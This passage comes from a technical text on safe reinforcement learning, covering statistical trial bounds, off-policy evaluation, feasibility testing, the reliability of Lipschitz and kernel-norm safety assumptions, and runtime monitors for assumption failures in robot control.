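The bound also holds only for independent trials of one fixed policy, under the conditions in which it will later run. Robot trials often share an operator or a setup, so they may not be independent. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects, not the number of trials. If a gripper handles ten objects thirty times each without a failure, the 300 trials may count as only ten independent trials, which raises the bound from 1 percent to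 26 percent. Choosing the policy after the trials also invalidates the bound. If 20 candidates each fail 1 percent of the time, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of them completes 299 trials without a failure.

Running the trials risks the same failures that they measure. A policy that fails 1 percent of the time will fail about three times in 299 runs, and on a real staircase each failure is a fall. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, a policy needs a failure rate of about 0.035 percent, almost 30 times lower than the 1 percent that the test can certify. Each new policy needs its own trials, so a designer can realistically test the starting policy this way but not every policy that the learner tries afterwards.

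### What simulators and recordings add

Failures in a simulator do no harm, but the simulator may be wrong. One remedy in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* is to run some starting positions both on the robot and in simulation, then correct the simulated failure rate by the average difference. This saves up to a quarter of the real trials if the two results are strongly correlated, and none if they are nearly uncorrelated. Suppose the robot and the simulator each fail in 10 percent of starts. If they fail in the same starts, the difference is always zero, and simulated trials are as useful as real ones for estimating the failure rate. If they fail independently, the difference varies more than the real results do, so the designer would do better to ignore the simulator.

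Off-policy evaluation uses recordings instead. It estimates the cost of a new policy $\pi$ from episodes produced by another policy $\mu$, the logging policy, and weights each episode by

$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The weighted average is correct on average if the designer knows $\mu$ and if $\mu$ has some chance of taking any action that $\pi$ might take. But the weights multiply at every step. If the logging policy $\mu$ chose between two actions by coin toss at each step and the new policy $\pi$ always picks one of them, on average only one episode in 1,024 is usable for 10-step episodes, and about one in a million for 20-step episodes.

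*The Certification Exponent* (2026) calculates how many recorded episodes the best possible test needs to certify that a new policy is better than the logging policy. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each episode at odds that are fair or unfavourable if the new policy is no better. In that case its expected wealth never rises above 1, so the wealth reaches $1/\delta$, the threshold for certification, with probability at most $\delta$, however often the designer checks the result. If the new policy is better, the logarithm of the wealth grows at an average rate of $K^*$ per episode. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $K^* = 0.01$, the test takes about 300 episodes.

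Often nobody knows the logging policy exactly, for example when humans made the decisions. Simão (2023), in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimates it from the data and still proves that the new policy is, with high probability, about as good as the old one. Such guarantees are relative to the old policy. If its expected cost was 40 and the budget was 25, a new policy could be much better and still be unsafe.

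*SNPL* (2025) instead tests candidates against separate safety measures, corrects for having selected them from the same data, and returns the old policy if none passes. Its guarantee is asymptotic, so it becomes accurate as the data grow. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) tests a trained language model in a similar way and returns no model if the candidate fails. Its guarantee holds only while users' prompts are similar to those used in training. The certificate in *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) covers even less, since it bounds the share of unsafe examples in a training set and not the behaviour of the policy trained on them.

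Visit counts can also show that an assumption behind an offline learning guarantee is false. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) examined the Soft-SPIBB algorithms, which their inventors and two later papers had described as provably safe. The proof assumed that the average uncertainty of the next state and action is less than $1/\gamma$ times that of the current ones, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. But uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits. If 100 visits to one state lead evenly to four others, each of those gets 25 visits and has twice the uncertainty, while $1/\gamma$ is about 1.01 for $\gamma = 0.99$. For any $\gamma$ above 0.71, an even split between two successor states is enough to break the assumption. On randomly generated MDPs, Scholl and colleagues found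 no case with $\gamma$ above 0.6 in which it held everywhere. They repaired the proof by requiring the new policy to choose actions that look better in the data than those of the old one.

### Testing whether any action is feasible

Trials of one policy cannot show that no safe policy exists. *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback* (Gangrade, Saligrama and colleagues, 2024) studies how to test whether a safe action exists for a single decision without states. It notes that earlier methods for such constrained problems all assume that a feasible action exists. An action $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, such as the doses of $d$ drugs. Each trial returns $m$ noisy scores, such as a kidney score from a blood test, whose averages are $Ax$ for an unknown matrix $A$. After the required levels are subtracted from the scores, the question is whether any allowed $x$ makes every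 component of $Ax$ at least zero.

They turn it into a game in which one player picks an action and the other then picks the constraint on which that action does worst. The value of the game is the signal level

$$\Gamma = \max_x \min_i \, (Ax)_i.$$

If $\Gamma$ is positive, some action meets every constraint with a margin of $\Gamma$. If it is negative, every action violates some constraint by at least $|\Gamma|$. The test therefore only has to find the sign of $\Gamma$. In each round it does the following:

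1. It computes the set of matrices $A$ that are plausible given the scores so far.
2. It finds the plausible matrix and the action for which the worst score is highest, and notes which constraint is the worst one there.
3. It tries that action and adds the observed score on that constraint to a running total.
4. It stops when the total is further from zero than learning errors and noise could explain, and answers "feasible" if the total is positive.

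In a feasible problem, the optimistic choice in step 2 soon leads to actions whose worst score is close to $\Gamma$, so after $t$ rounds the total is about $t\Gamma$. In an infeasible one, every action fails somewhere and the test learns where, so the total falls at a rate of at least $|\Gamma|$ per round. Learning errors and noise together grow like $d\sqrt{t}$. The trend overtakes them when $t|\Gamma|$ exceeds $d\sqrt{t}$, which gives

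$$t \approx \frac{d^2}{\Gamma^2},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The number of constraints enters only through a logarithm. With ten drugs, the formula gives 400 trials for a signal level of 0.5, 10,000 for 0.1 and a million for 0.01.

Any test needs many trials when a problem is close to the edge of feasibility. Even if the designer knew which action is best and which constraint limits it, finding the sign of that action's score $\Gamma$ would take on the order of $1/\Gamma^2$ trials. For example, scores of $+0.01$ and $-0.01$ differ by only 0.02, while the noise in each trial is about 1, so many trials must be averaged to tell them apart. If $\Gamma$ is exactly zero, the running total has no trend and the test may never stop. Gangrade and colleagues also prove that some feasible problems need on the order of $d/\Gamma^2$ trials, because the only feasible direction may be hidden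 among $d$ similar ones. It is not known whether the number of trials needed grows like $d$ or $d^2$.

For a single decision, a positive $\Gamma$ is the largest safety margin. Slater's condition is therefore hardest to check when the margin is small, which is also when the regret bounds that depend on it are weakest. Still, checking feasibility is usually much easier than finding the best action, because the best action tends to lie at a limit, whereas $\Gamma$ depends on the safest action.

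Step 2 of the method is computationally hard even with one constraint, so the paper's simulations use a simplified set of plausible matrices. The test also tries any action that might be feasible, with no protection against those that turn out to be infeasible, so it suits a laboratory or a simulator better than a robot on a landing. In a constrained MDP with known transitions and unknown costs, the visit frequencies $q(s,a)$ could serve as $x$, since expected cost is linear in them. With the cliff car's 75 state-action pairs, $d^2$ would be 5,625 before dividing by $\Gamma^2$.

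### Separate tests for safety and performance

A designer often has a short list of candidates and can test safety and performance separately. *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (Cai and Kandasamy, 2025) gives the example of drugs, which laboratories can test separately for potency, toxicity and solubility. In its model, a candidate is feasible if its average score on every safety test is below one half. The number of trials needed to settle one test grows as the inverse square of the distance between the candidate's average score and one half.

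A candidate must pass every safety test to be accepted, so one failure is enough to reject it. With a safety limit of 0.5, the testing a score needs is one over the square of its distance from the limit. A drug with scores of 0.9 and 0.4 can be rejected on the first score alone, which takes $1/0.4^2$, or about 6, units of testing. Accepting a drug with scores of 0.4 and 0.4 takes $100 + 100 = 200$ units, and a single score of 0.49 takes 10,000. A candidate that performs clearly worse than one already known to be feasible needs no safety test.

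In each round, the paper's algorithm compares the performance of the two leading candidates and runs at most one safety test on each. For very small error probabilities, the number of samples it needs matches the paper's lower bound, and it outperformed the other methods on both synthetic and real drug data. The same approach would work for choosing between several ready-made starting policies, but each safety test would again require running the policy.

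### Why data can refute a smoothness bound but not confirm it

Methods such as SafeMDP certify unvisited states from a bound on how fast safety changes, either a Lipschitz constant $L$ or a kernel-norm bound $B$. Two measurements can prove that $L$ is too small. If each measurement $y$ has an error of at most $E$, then

$$L \ge \frac{|y - y'| - 2E}{d(s,s')}.$$

With values of 1.0 and 0.65 at a distance of 0.1, and $E = 0.02$, the true Lipschitz constant is at least 3.1, so an assumed value of 2 is wrong. But no number of measurements can prove that a constant is large enough, because the function could drop suddenly between two measured points. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, states that an upper bound is impossible unless every point has been sampled, but proves that a lower confidence bound approaches the true constant as the sample grows.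 The lower bound is a reasonable estimate, but it approaches the constant from below, and a constant that is too low can make an unsafe action look safe.

Additional assumptions can give an upper bound on the slope. If the slope changes by at most 10 per unit of distance and measurements on a line are 0.1 apart, the true slope is at most 1 above the steepest slope between neighbours. The designer then has to justify the limit of 10. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) assumes random sampling instead. With at least $\frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$ samples, the estimated constant fails for less than a share $\epsilon$ of new samples, with probability $1-\delta$. For $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$ this requires 300 samples, about as many as the clean trials needed for a 1 percent failure bound. The guarantee doesn't cover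 the remaining 1 percent, which may contain the cliff, and it doesn't apply to an exploring agent, whose next state isn't drawn at random from the same distribution as the earlier samples.

Measurements can also disprove a bound $B$ on the kernel norm but cannot confirm it. A designer can compute the smallest norm of any function that passes through the measured points, and if that norm exceeds $B$, the bound is wrong. If it doesn't, the true function's norm may still exceed $B$, because adding a function that is zero at every measured point leaves the data unchanged and can make the norm as large as one likes.

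### The dispute over safe Bayesian optimization

Safe Bayesian optimization tunes a machine's settings by trial and must never try a setting whose result falls below a threshold. Its best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, uses much the same certificates as SafeMDP. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that SafeOpt's guarantee does not hold for the algorithm as used in practice. To their knowledge, every existing implementation replaced the proven width of the confidence band with a guess, such as two standard deviations.

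SafeOpt was run 10,000 times on one simulated function. With a confidence band of two standard deviations, 2,862 runs tried an unsafe setting. With the band width from the safety proof and the function's true norm, none did. When the norm was set to a quarter of its true value, 1,338 runs tried an unsafe setting, although the chosen $\delta$ of 0.01 should have allowed only about 100. Assuming a very large norm does not solve the problem, because the band can become so wide that exploration stops altogether.

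Fiedler and colleagues' own algorithm, LoSBO, relies on $L$ and a noise limit instead of the norm, and its guarantee has no failure probability. The statistical model only decides which certified setting to try next, so it can no longer endanger safety. But they do not prove that LoSBO explores well, and $L$ remains an assumption. They reject estimating $L$ first because the measurements for the estimate would already have to be safe.

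Other methods estimate the norm during the search. The method in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data so far and uses a value near the top of their norms as its bound. The proof assumes that the real function's norm is drawn at random from the same distribution as the generated norms. *PACSBO* (2024), an earlier algorithm of this type, required the generated norms to exceed the true one on average. The newer estimate was too low for only 2 of 200 test functions, well within the permitted 10 percent, but those functions were generated by a similar random procedure, which makes the assumption more likely to hold. The paper acknowledges that the assumption amounts to having access to nature's probability distribution. Its algorithm tuned a real pendulum in 30 trials, none of them unsafe.

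Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, measure a function on finer and finer grids and track how the smallest norm consistent with the measurements rises. For sufficiently smooth functions and certain kernels, theory describes how fast it approaches the true norm, so they can extrapolate. They report that their upper estimate was never too low, but their table shows one exception, a sine wave, where it is too low by 0.00007 on a norm of 4.5. The method needs noise-free measurements that can be taken safely anywhere in the domain, and a dense grid of up to 6,561 points for two variables. This suits their example of replacing a slow controller with a fast copy, but not an agent that has to explore safely.

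So the bound remains an assumption in practice. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) describes finding a reliable but not overly cautious bound as an open problem, and suggests multiplying the smallest possible norm by a safety factor.

### Watching the assumptions during training

Some assumption failures can be observed while the agent learns. The table applies when the event in question has probability $q$ each time it could occur.

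| Assumption | Observation that refutes it | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| a transition is impossible | the transition occurs once | $1/q$ trials of the action |
| cost or noise stays below a limit | one value above the limit | $1/q$ steps |
| safety changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance | two measurements that differ by too much | until the agent measures both sides of the steep part |
| the agent never leaves the invariant set | one state outside it | none, but failure may already be unavoidable |
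| a failure rate has not risen | too many failures for the assumed rate | dozens of trials or more |

One observation is enough for the first four rows, but that observation can be the accident. If the designer assumes perfect brakes, a single failure at $(5,1)$ moves the cliff car to $(4,1)$ and harmlessly exposes the error. The same failure at $(0,1)$ sends the car over the edge. A designer can therefore test the brakes many times far from the edge before letting the agent drive near it. Such tests can still miss very rare failures.

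The betting method can also detect a change in a probability, though this takes longer. Suppose the shield assumes that the brakes fail in at most 5 percent of uses, and wear has raised the rate to 15 percent. A monitor starts with a wealth of 1, triples it at each failure and multiplies it by 0.85/0.95 at each success. It raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. While the failure rate is at most 5 percent, the expected wealth never grows, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 percent over the whole run. At 15 percent, the alarm comes after about 43 uses.

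If the wear sets in only after 900 uses, the test's wealth has by then shrunk to almost nothing, and the alarm takes about 700 more uses. Starting a new test every 100 uses solves this. In a run of 1,000 uses, an alarm level of 200 keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the tests detect the change after about 75 uses. During that time the car drives with brakes three times as unreliable as the shield assumes.

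When an alarm goes off, exploration and policy updates should stop first, because every certificate that used the false assumption is no longer valid. The machine should stop only if stopping is safe. If a measurement shows that $L$ is larger than assumed, the certified region shrinks, and the agent may already be outside it. The agent can go back through states where it has measured safety directly, since those measurements don't depend on $L$. SafeMDP as published doesn't include such a return step.

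A fallback policy helps only if its certificate doesn't depend on the assumption that failed. If the alarm concerns worn brakes, a certificate for an emergency stop that assumes new brakes no longer applies. Before training begins, the designer has to prepare a fallback that allows for the higher failure rate, such as one that starts braking earlier.
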